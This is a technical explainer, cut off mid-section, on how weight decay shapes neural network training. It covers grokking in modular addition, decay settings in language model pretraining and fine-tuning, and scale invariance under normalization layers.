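When a network is trained on modular addition, weight decay seems to change the function it computes as well as the size of its weights. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. The input represents each number as an unrelated symbol, so it doesn't show that 4 follows 3. The network trains on some of the p² possible pairs, and its accuracy on the rest shows whether it has learned to add.

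In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered that networks trained on tables of this kind can generalize very late. In their best-known run, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It answered the training pairs almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it generalized very little before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to answer the held-out pairs equally well.

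### Two solutions to one task

A network can fit the training pairs by memorizing them, as a lookup table does, but this is no help with other pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the alternative by taking apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. It places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation:

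1. For a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, the network converts a into the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, and does the same for b.
2. It combines these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct c.
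4. It adds these cosines over the frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency alone separates the answers poorly, because the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.9985. With all five weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

A weighted sum of these cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Other networks trained on the task can look different inside, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that they share one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

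Nanda and colleagues then removed either the five frequencies or everything else at each training checkpoint. They found that the rotation algorithm grew steadily while held-out accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay cleared away the memorized part.

### Why decay would favor the general circuit

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation, and a logit is the score a classifier gives to a possible answer. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). They argue that the general circuit replaces the memorizing one because it is more efficient.

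Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the correct logit rises further above the others, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Weight decay opposes this growth because larger logits usually need larger weights. Training can therefore still improve the penalized objective by producing the same logits with smaller weights.

Suppose both circuits add to the correct logit on the training pairs, and each acts like a product of two layers, so that its squared norm is proportional to the logit it contributes. Let each unit of logit require 1 unit of squared norm in the general circuit and 4 in the memorizing one. A total logit of 10 then requires a squared norm of 40 if the memorizing circuit supplies all of it, 25 if each supplies half, and 10 if the general circuit supplies all of it. The training outputs are the same in all three cases,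 so only the penalty drives the shift. On a held-out pair, the memorizing circuit adds to the logit of a wrong answer instead, so the network's answer becomes correct when the general circuit's share passes one half.

Because the penalty is proportional to the logit, the mixture with the smallest penalty contains no memorization, which is the same L1 effect as in the two-weight problem. In a single layer, the penalty would grow with the square of the logit, and the split with the smallest penalty would leave 2 of the 10 units with the memorizing circuit.

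The delay also requires the general circuit to form more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths were learned. The simulation generalized immediately when they let both tables strengthen at the same speed, and never generalized when they made the general table less efficient. They leave open why general circuits form slowly in real networks.

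By this argument, the amount of training data should also matter. Each new training pair gives the memorizing circuit more to store, so the weight norm it needs per unit of logit should rise, while the norm the general circuit needs should stay the same. Below some critical number of pairs, the memorizing circuit needs less norm than the general one. That number should not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as it is above zero.

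Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. The weight norm needed to produce a given logit grew with the number of training pairs for memorization but not for the general circuit. They then took networks that had already generalized and continued training them on a small subset of the same pairs. When the subset was below a certain size, held-out accuracy fell sharply to nearly zero, and this threshold was almost the same at every strength of weight decay. This "ungrokking" is the best evidence for the theory, because the networks lost an ability without seeing any new examples, at a point where the theory predicted a sharp change.

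A further result is weaker evidence. The theory allowed, but did not require, the two circuits to coexist near the critical size and give middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs, trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, clearly ended that way, but Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these runs would have generalized fully with more training. The argument also assumes an L2 penalty, although the experiments used AdamW, whose objective is less clear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the efficiency account and cites both predictions as confirmed.

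### How long the switch takes

The strength of decay can determine when a circuit comes to dominate, even if it does not determine which one does. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives the delay for networks trained with squared error and an L2 penalty. With learning rate η and decay coefficient δ, decay alone multiplies each weight by 1 − ηδ at every step.

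After the network has fitted the training data, the penalty still keeps its outputs slightly short of their targets, just as it kept the product of two weights short of c by γ. One can split the target outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength Λ that measures how easily small changes to the weights move the outputs along that pattern. (These strengths are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the neural tangent kernel.) In a network with one hidden layer, the fraction of a pattern missing from the outputs is 2δ/(Λ + 2δ), in suitable units, so weaker patterns fall further short. If 2δ is 0.2, about 2% is missing where Λ is 10, and 67% where Λ is 0.1.

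The missing part continues to act as a training signal. In a simplified model that follows one pattern, Λ changes at the rate

dΛ/dt = 2δ(ay/(Λ + 2δ) − Λ),

where y is the pattern's size in the target and a is the strength of the feedback from the error to Λ. For modular addition the patterns are waves like those in the rotation algorithm, and held-out answers flip to correct once these waves are strong enough. The whole rate carries a factor of δ, so when decay is weak the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to 1/(ηδ).

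To test this, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps, each with a different combination of learning rate and decay. At weak decay, the border between networks that only memorized and networks that generalized lay where the product of learning rate and decay, ηδ, was near 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Over the full training run, decay at that rate would shrink a weight that received no other updates to about 7% of its original size. A grid of 1,890 transformers showed the same inverse relation between learning rate and decay, even though transformers don't satisfy the theory's assumptions.

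Stronger decay helped only up to a point. In the fitted theory, the waves can no longer grow strong enough for generalization above about 7 × 10⁻⁴, and the networks stop fitting the training data at slightly stronger decay. One network reached 94.8% training accuracy and then fell to 20.4%. Pracher and colleagues fitted these limits to the same grid, so the results support the theory's general form more than its numerical values.

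Linear models with fixed features can also show the 1/(ηδ) delay, so the delay does not prove that a network is learning new features. An intervention on 40 matched pairs of networks gives more direct evidence. In each pair, one network spent its first 3,000 steps under an extra penalty that pushed its tangent kernel towards that of a trained network. Both then trained on the same objective. The networks given the early penalty reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

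### The LLC rises, then falls

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues tracked the LLC through training to test whether the switch is also a move to a more degenerate solution. Their network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its input. They trained it on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 53, with squared error, batches of 128, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and weight decay of 10⁻⁵, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

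Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated LLC, which is computed from only the training data, rose to a peak and then declined as held-out accuracy rose. The trace of the Hessian followed a similar pattern. After both accuracies had levelled off, the LLC kept falling until it plateaued, while the trace began to rise.

The LLC can fall while the trace rises because the LLC depends on how many directions the data constrain, and the trace depends on how strongly. For example, changing the loss from w₁² + w₂² to 100w₁² lowers the LLC from 1 to 1/2 and raises the trace from 4 to 200. In Cullen and colleagues' interpretation, continued training in the late stage frees some directions and sharpens the others without changing the network's answers.

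They repeated the experiment with other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay, and report that the LLC tracked generalization throughout. They measured the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and held-out accuracy, counting only runs that ended with at least 95% held-out accuracy. Higher learning rates gave less severe grokking and a lower peak LLC, and the trend in severity appeared at several strengths of decay. These sweeps show that the LLC still tracks generalization when weight decay changes, but they don't show that more decay leads to a lower LLC.

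Training loss can differ even when training accuracy is the same, so part of the change in the LLC could reflect a better fit. A reader of *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) raised this objection to an earlier set of estimates, in which the LLC rose as the training loss fell and did not clearly mark the start of generalization. The objection is weaker for the later decline in the LLC that Cullen and colleagues found, because the training loss had fallen sharply long before then.

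The local learning coefficient (LLC) has predicted the timing of grokking poorly. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. The grokking delay was only weakly related to the estimated change in free energy.

### The formulas give the opposite ranking

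Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the LLC of each solution, where K is the number of hidden units:

| Solution | Formula | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalizing | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

At equal width, the formulas give the generalizing solution an LLC about three times the upper bound for the memorizing one. If the formulas applied as they stand, the LLC should rise when the network generalizes.

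This problem might be resolved if the trained network uses only some of its units. The paper allows for this by replacing K with the number of distinct active units. The generalizing value would fall below 27,136 only if that number were 343 or less, about a third of the width. This is conceivable, because weight decay can silence units or make them identical, as Ziyin's theorem describes. However, Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the width, and took this as evidence that a wide network is more than a small one with redundant units. The LLC would also grow this way if networks of every width used the same fraction of their units, so the active units need to be counted directly to tell which explanation is right.

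The two formulas also count different weights. The formula for memorizing treats the input weights as fixed and counts only the pK output weights. The formula for generalizing lets all the weights vary. Each unit has 3p weights, but one rescaling of them leaves the output unchanged, so the formula counts 3p − 1 per unit. If the memorizing network's input weights can vary too, the same count gives K(3p − 1)/2 for both networks, which removes the reversal but leaves them tied.

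The λ value for the generalizing solution is too high for this network. The loss depends on the weights only through 53 outputs for each of 2,809 pairs, or 148,877 numbers, so the data can constrain at most that many directions. The formula sets λ to half the number of constrained directions, so λ should not exceed about 74,400, or about 29,800 for the 1,123 training pairs alone.

To recover the claimed ranking, one would have to count all the weights in both solutions and show that the generalizing one has fewer active units. Until then, the ranking rests on the measured curves, which cannot test the formulas because the estimates changed by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings. The sampler also used t = 30, so an estimate of 27,136 would require an average excess loss of about 900, whereas a network that outputs only zeros has a squared error of 1 per example.

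The ranking also does not always hold. On a sine-wave fitting task, Lakkapragada mentions a wide network that memorized but had a lower LLC than a linear model that generalized. The two models had different architectures, so the one with the lower LLC did not necessarily learn the simpler function.

### Grokking with little or no decay

The best-known example of grokking, a million-step run by Power and colleagues, used no weight decay. They turned it off to show how late generalization can begin. Nanda and colleagues, however, found no grokking in their transformers without regularization. Training length may explain part of the disagreement, since Nanda and colleagues' standard runs lasted 40,000 steps and the run by Power and colleagues showed little generalization before step 100,000. Rounding errors can also stall grokking when there is no weight decay.

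The theory of the delay suggests comparing experiments by the product of the learning rate, the weight decay coefficient and the number of steps until the network generalizes. This product measures how much decay alone could have shrunk the weights by then. A product of 1 corresponds to shrinking them to about 37% of their original size.

| Experiment | Learning rate × decay | Steps to generalize | Product |
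|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 10⁻³ | about 10,000 | about 10 |
| Pracher and colleagues, transformers | varied | varied | 0.92 (median) |
| Cullen and colleagues | 10⁻⁹ | under 900,000 | under 0.001 |
| Power and colleagues, best-known run | 0 | about 1,000,000 | 0 |

In Cullen and colleagues' experiment, weight decay under plain gradient descent or AdamW would have shrunk a weight that received no gradient from the data by less than 0.1% over the whole run. Decay therefore probably didn't cause the switch or the later fall in the local learning coefficient (LLC), which they partly attribute to it. Gradient noise from the small batches is a more likely cause. Decay could have mattered if they used Adam with an L2 penalty, because Adam can magnify a tiny penalty when the gradients from the data are small.

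Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits, and that the speed of the switch depends on the combined strength of this bias and weight decay. This would explain why weakening the decay slows grokking but does not prevent it. The suggestion is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it.

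Other results also suggest that the switch has causes beyond a preference for small weights. Power and colleagues compared training methods on a table of permutations and found that training with decay towards zero needed less than half as much data as most alternatives. Decay towards the network's random starting weights worked almost as well. This second method penalizes distance from the starting weights rather than size, although the two penalties are similar when the starting weights are small.

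In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay in generalizing to large starting weights. As the weight norm grows, the training loss typically falls and then stays low, while the test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data quickly but generalize only after weight decay has brought the norm down into that range. By controlling the norm, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

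Other theories attribute grokking to a shift from lazy training to feature learning. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. It can fit the training pairs this way but generalizes poorly, and it improves once the features start to change. Pracher and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues could produce or remove grokking by changing a single setting that controls how lazy the training is. In the spectral theory, the error left over from the weight decay penalty drives this change in features, so the two explanations are compatible when weight decay is present.

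Grokking can also occur without learning new features. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that has no layers of learned features. The paper suggests that grokking can occur in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity. Weight decay is one way to penalize complexity, and it is very effective in small transformers trained on modular addition.

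## Weight decay in language model training

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). During pretraining, the long first phase of its training, it usually reads most texts only once, whereas the networks that learned modular addition saw the same few thousand pairs repeatedly. Developers still almost always use weight decay, most often AdamW with a decay coefficient δ of 0.1, and they usually justify it as a way to limit overfitting.

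That account fits single-pass training poorly. When every batch of text is new, the loss on a batch before the update estimates the loss on unseen text, so there is little overfitting to prevent. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 50,000 batches of web text. Even without decay, its training and held-out losses were almost equal. Models with decay of 0.1 or 0.3 ended with a lower training loss than the model without decay, although decay should have raised that loss if it only limited how closely the model fit the training data.

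### Larger steps relative to the weights

D'Angelo and colleagues explain the improvement through the effective learning rate, which for AdamW is roughly the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. A step of a given length turns a short weight vector more than a long one. Weights tend to grow during training, so without decay each step changes the network less and less. Decay keeps the weights smaller, so each step is larger relative to them.

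To test this, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate at every step to match the effective learning rate of a run with decay. The two loss curves matched throughout, so a different learning rate schedule can reproduce decay's effect on the loss. An ordinary L2 penalty also lowered the final loss, and decay helped under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so the effect does not depend on the details of AdamW.

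The same idea explains an odd feature of these runs: decay made the loss worse for most of training and better only near the end. For a simple linear problem, the excess error after t steps with learning rate η is at most about

(1 − ημ)ᵗD² + ησ²,

where μ is the smallest curvature, D the starting distance from the optimum and σ² the gradient noise. A larger η shrinks the first term faster but increases the second. When the schedule lowers the learning rate at the end, the noise term falls and the extra progress remains.

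The matched schedule worked only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language model training, the runs without decay diverged partway through. Bfloat16 stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format, so it rounds values between 128 and 256 to whole numbers. Scores of 130.2 and 130.4 both become 130. Ni, Liu and colleagues (*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, 2025) give this rounding as a reason to keep decay even where it does not lower the loss, because weights grow larger without it.

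In a further test with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, D'Angelo and colleagues found that all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay diverged late in training and never recovered. Runs with weight decay stayed stable, as did 32-bit training without it. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the divergence but slowed training.

### AdamW's weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, describe decay as setting how long the weights remember past updates. If u is the gradient after Adam's rescaling, one step of AdamW is

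wₜ = (1 − ηδ)wₜ₋₁ − ηuₜ.

With τ = 1/(ηδ), this becomes

wₜ = (1 − 1/τ)wₜ₋₁ + (1/τ)(−uₜ/δ),

which is an exponential moving average of −u/δ. An update from τ steps ago counts about 37% as much as the newest one. With a learning rate of 0.0006 and decay of 0.1, τ is about 16,700 steps, a third of the main run by D'Angelo and colleagues. Without decay, τ is infinite and the weights are their starting values plus every update, however old.

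The same equation shows why decay raises the effective learning rate. Suppose the updates are pure noise, each adding about η² to a weight's variance. Decay removes a fraction 2ηδ of the variance per step, so noise and decay balance when the weight's typical size is √(η/(2δ)). Without decay, the size after n steps is about η√n and keeps growing. A simulation of Adam in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) closely followed both formulas. With a learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 0.1, the size settles at about 0.07. Without decay, it reaches 0.14 after 20,000 steps, which makes the effective learning rate half of what it is with decay.

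Real gradients are not pure noise, and the learning rate usually changes during training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that the pull towards zero weakens as the learning rate η falls, because AdamW multiplies δ by η. The time scale τ therefore lengthens late in training.

Wang and Aitchison propose that the best τ, measured in passes through the data, stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. A longer average smooths out more noise but also keeps more updates from when the network was worse. If one pass takes more steps, τ must cover more steps, so δ must fall. *Straight to Zero* (2025) states the rule as dividing the decay by K when there is K times as much data.

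They tested the proposal on image classifiers trained on 80,000 to 1.28 million images. The best weight decay fell sharply as the dataset grew, while the best time scale, measured in passes over the data, changed much less. A 124-million-parameter language model showed the same pattern when trained on a quarter, half and all of a web text collection, though that experiment used about four passes over the data and only one run per setting.

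### One pass or many

Single-pass training experiments give conflicting results on how much weight decay helps. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared decay strengths across training lengths at a fixed learning rate. *AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) trained models of four sizes on unrepeated text. Ni and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model either on 96 billion different tokens or on one billion tokens repeated 96 times. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) also repeated a small dataset, and tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size.

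| Source | Parameters | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo and colleagues | 124 million | about 3.3 billion, once | Decay of 0.1 or 0.3 beats none |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 million | 1 to 8.4 billion, once | 0.5 beats 0.1 |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 million | 16.8 billion, once | 0.1 beats 0.5 and none |
| He and colleagues | 1 billion | 8.9 billion, once | Perplexity 14.66 with the best uniform decay, 16.11 with none |
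| Ni and colleagues | 1 billion | 96 billion, once | No gain from decay |
| Ni and colleagues | 1 billion | 1 billion, 96 times | Much worse without decay |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million, 8 to 16 times | Best decay 0.8 to 3.2 |

The coefficients are not all comparable. He et al. used Adam with coefficients between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. If applied as decoupled decay, these would shrink the weights by less than 0.1% in 100,000 steps, so the large effect presumably comes from an L2 penalty that Adam magnifies.

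Ni and colleagues found no gain from weight decay in a long single-pass run, but Semenov and colleagues found zero decay clearly worse. This conflict is harder to explain. It may come from the learning rate schedule each team used, because a run without decay needs a different schedule to do equally well.

The moving average accounts better for the effect of training length. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Tessa Han and three colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B with several decay strengths on 30 billion and on 210 billion tokens. The decay with the lowest held-out loss was 0.6 for the short run and 0.1 for the long one. With their batch size and peak learning rate, these values imply a τ of about 4,200 of 14,300 steps (29%) for the short run and 25,000 of 100,000 steps (25%) for the long one. The best decay therefore fell sixfold, while the best τ hardly changed as a share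 of training. The agreement is partly luck, because they tested few values on the long run and used a different learning rate schedule. In their three Llama-2 models, the best tested decay implies a τ from 17% to 84% of the run.

### When the data repeat

Overfitting returns when a model is trained on the same text many times. To study a future with plenty of computing power but little new text, Kim and colleagues limited training to 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, held-out loss rose after too many passes, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After they tuned the decay, every increase in model size improved results.

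| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes | Best decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

The paper's headline figure, a best decay 30 times the usual value, applies only to the two largest models. Part of the increase in the best decay with model size offsets a lower learning rate. The product ηδ is 0.0024 for the smallest model and 0.0032 for the largest, so τ hardly differs, even though δ differs by a factor of four.

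The best weight decay also depends on whether a model will be used alone or averaged with others. Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of several separately trained models and found that this worked best when each was trained with less decay and more passes over the data than the best single model. Each model then overfits more, but the models probably overfit in different ways, so averaging cancels some of their errors.

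Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the tradeoff by fitting a formula to hundreds of models. Let N be the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The simplest version of their formula for the held-out loss is

E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U,

where the other letters are fitted constants. The first three terms are the standard scaling law, which treats repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term adds a cost for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data.

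Decay changes the constants in opposite directions:

| Decay | Lowest reachable loss, E | Overfitting coefficient, P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.0231 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 0.0129 |
| 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.0071 |
| 3.0 | 2.79 | 0.0008 |

Raising decay from 0.1 to 1.0 thus reduces the loss added by each repeat by about 70%, but increases the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are. For example, for a model with 250 million parameters trained on 800 million new tokens, the fitted law gives a loss of about 3.27 with decay of 0.1 and 3.32 with decay of 1.0. If the model instead reads 100 million tokens eight times, repetition adds about 0.24 to the loss with decay of 0.1 and 0.11 with decay of 1.0, according to a more accurate version of the law that adds exponents to the last term. The stronger decay then gives the lower total loss, about 3.43 compared with 3.51.

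Lovelace and colleagues then trained models at the sizes and numbers of passes over the data that the law recommended. With 250 million different tokens and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, a weight decay of 1.0 gave a perplexity of 20.34, compared with 23.13 for a weight decay of 0.1. This is stronger evidence than the quality of the fit, because they chose the configurations before seeing the results.

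In single-pass training, Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 raised the loss at every computing budget, whereas Han and colleagues got their lowest losses at 0.5 to 1.0 when they trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The studies used different models and training settings, and the best decay depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so neither result gives a value to copy into another training run.

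A second scaling study supports the link between model size and overfitting. The standard scaling law has separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that limited data raises the loss of small and large models equally. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that limited data raised the loss of larger models more, and that a formula combining the two terms fitted better.

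Xu and colleagues also found that too little weight decay had distorted an earlier comparison, in which diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, had seemed to perform better than ordinary models when trained on repeated data. At 257 million parameters and decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion model's figure is only an upper bound on its loss, so the two are about equal. The ordinary model's improvement is not due to decay alone, since its learning rate and number of passes through the data were also retuned.

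### Better fine-tuning from a worse starting loss

After pretraining a language model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Han and colleagues asked whether the weight decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss also gives the best fine-tuned model.

They pretrained Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo-2-1B, using 3 to 11 decay strengths for each size and amount of data. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks: six that require written-out reasoning, five on language understanding and common sense, and one on safety. The table shows which tested decay strength gave the lowest held-out loss after pretraining and which gave the best average performance on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

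| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.6088 to 2.6208, yet the model performed noticeably better after fine-tuning. A decay of 1.0 raised the loss much further, to 2.7064, and lowered average accuracy on five standard benchmarks from 61% to 56%, but after fine-tuning this model also outperformed the one trained with a decay of 0.1.

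The models in this comparison may differ in more than weight decay, because the one with decay of 0.1 came from an earlier project, while Han and colleagues trained the others themselves. The shorter OLMo-2-1B runs do not have this problem. In those runs, higher decay gave better fine-tuned models at each of three pretraining learning rates, and it still did so when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and decay used in fine-tuning. However, models that learned the new tasks better sometimes also lost more of their earlier abilities.

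For the safety task, Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 examples about safety. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, and another model rated how harmful each response was on a scale from 0 to 4. They include safety among the tasks on which pretraining with weight decay above 0.1 helped, but they present the scores only in plots, and 100 requests is a small test. The result suggests that pretraining settings can affect how well safety training works, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

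Han and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models and found three differences. The first was in the accuracy of linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's internal activity. The probes classified movie reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. Their accuracy generally rose with weight decay at every layer, and models with higher probe accuracy tended to do better after fine-tuning. A probe can succeed even when features overlap, so higher accuracy is not evidence of less superposition.

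In OLMo-2-1B, decay of 1.0 also roughly halved the effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices in the attention layers, measured as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. The product of the value and output matrices stayed close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product held steady for decay up to 1.0 and collapsed above that, and performance dropped sharply with it. The theory of matrix products predicts lower rank for both pairs, but it does not explain why the query-key product is so much more sensitive to decay.

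More weight decay also narrowed the gap between the finished model's loss on held-out text and its loss on training text. D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no such gap in single-pass training. Both findings can be true if the gap is small but still shrinks steadily as decay increases.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations rest on correlations. Decay changes the probes, the rank and the gap together, and the experiments do not show which of them, if any, improves fine-tuning.

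### Similar loss, different network

The single-pass gains in loss are evidence of better optimization. They do not show that decay leads to a different kind of solution, because the matched learning rate schedule reproduced them without decay. The results with repeated data show that decay improves generalization, but these studies do not compare models at the same training loss.

The fine-tuning results come closer to showing a different solution. OLMo-2-1B performed better after fine-tuning even though its pretraining loss got worse, so better optimization of that loss cannot explain the improvement. In the shorter runs, some models with similar losses also performed differently after fine-tuning. The cause could still be the larger effective learning rate rather than the smaller weights themselves. Fine-tuning a model trained without decay on the matched schedule would test this, but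 neither D'Angelo and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report doing so.

An experiment on images shows why the path training takes might matter. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay but different learning rates, then lowered the learning rate to the same small value in every run. The networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalized objective, but only those that had started with a large learning rate reached the lowest test error.

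D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that weight decay maintains gradient noise by preventing the weights from growing so large that the loss is almost zero, and that with a large learning rate, this noise moves training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Experiments support the conjecture, but they apply it only to training with many passes over the data.

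There appear to be no published estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate a solution is, across decay strengths in language models. The drop in attention rank cannot replace such estimates, because effective rank does not count small singular values, while a small but nonzero singular value can still count fully towards the LLC. The OLMo-2-1B models trained on 30 billion tokens would suit this measurement, since they cover eleven decay strengths and some pairs are likely to have nearly equal losses. The LLC sampler's settings would have to allow for the smaller weights that strong decay produces.

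## Normalization layers: scale invariance, step size and sharpness

In language models, weight decay seems to help mostly by keeping each training step large relative to the weights. When a normalization layer immediately follows a group of weights, this is weight decay's only direct effect, because the size of those weights doesn't affect the network's output.

### What normalization layers compute

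A normalization layer takes a set of signals x, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

y = gain × (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + shift.

Training learns a gain and a shift for each channel (one of the numbers that make up a layer's signal), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, describe the common types, which differ mainly in how they compute the mean and the spread:

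- Batch normalization computes them for each channel, over all the examples in a batch. It is common in image classifiers.
- Layer normalization (LayerNorm) computes them for each token, over its channels.
- Root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm) also works on one token at a time, but it skips the mean and divides by √(mean of x² + ε). LLaMA and many other recent language models use it.

If a token's four channels hold (1, 1, 7, 7), the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm returns (−1, −1, 1, 1) before the gain and shift. The root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm returns (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4). Doubling all four inputs changes neither result.

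### Which weights are scale-invariant

When batch normalization directly follows a layer, each unit's incoming weights form a scale-invariant group. Doubling them doubles the unit's output on every example, and the normalization divides that factor out. When LayerNorm or RMSNorm directly follows a layer, the whole weight matrix forms one group, because the normalization divides all channels by the same number. The gains, the shifts and the network's last layer are not scale-invariant.

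Most transformers place normalization before the weights instead. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every attention or feed-forward layer takes a normalized copy of this vector as input and adds its output to the original. Doubling the query matrix doubles the attention scores, and doubling a feed-forward layer's output matrix doubles what that layer adds relative to everything else in the stream, so neither matrix is scale-invariant on its own.

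The token embeddings and all the parameters that write into the residual stream are scale-invariant together if the output layer has its own weights rather than reusing the embeddings. Multiplying them all by the same constant multiplies the whole stream by that constant, which every later normalization removes. Some models also normalize the queries and keys themselves, and *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) points out that this makes the query and key matrices scale-invariant too.

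Theories of transformer training often assume more scale invariance than this. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) assumes exact scale invariance for the matrices it studies, but calls this a strong idealization that residual connections, biases and the unnormalized last layer break. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) treats attention projections in two small language models as scale-invariant, and finds that an identity from its theory holds to within 32-bit rounding error. These projections are not exactly scale-invariant, so the close agreement suggests that the identity does not depend on scale invariance.

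### Gradients at right angles to the weights

Scale invariance means that L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c. Three facts follow from differentiating this equation:

- w · ∇L(w) = 0, so the gradient is at right angles to the weights.
- ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c, so the gradient shrinks as 1/|w|.
- H(cw) = H(w)/c², where H is the Hessian, so the curvature shrinks as 1/|w|².

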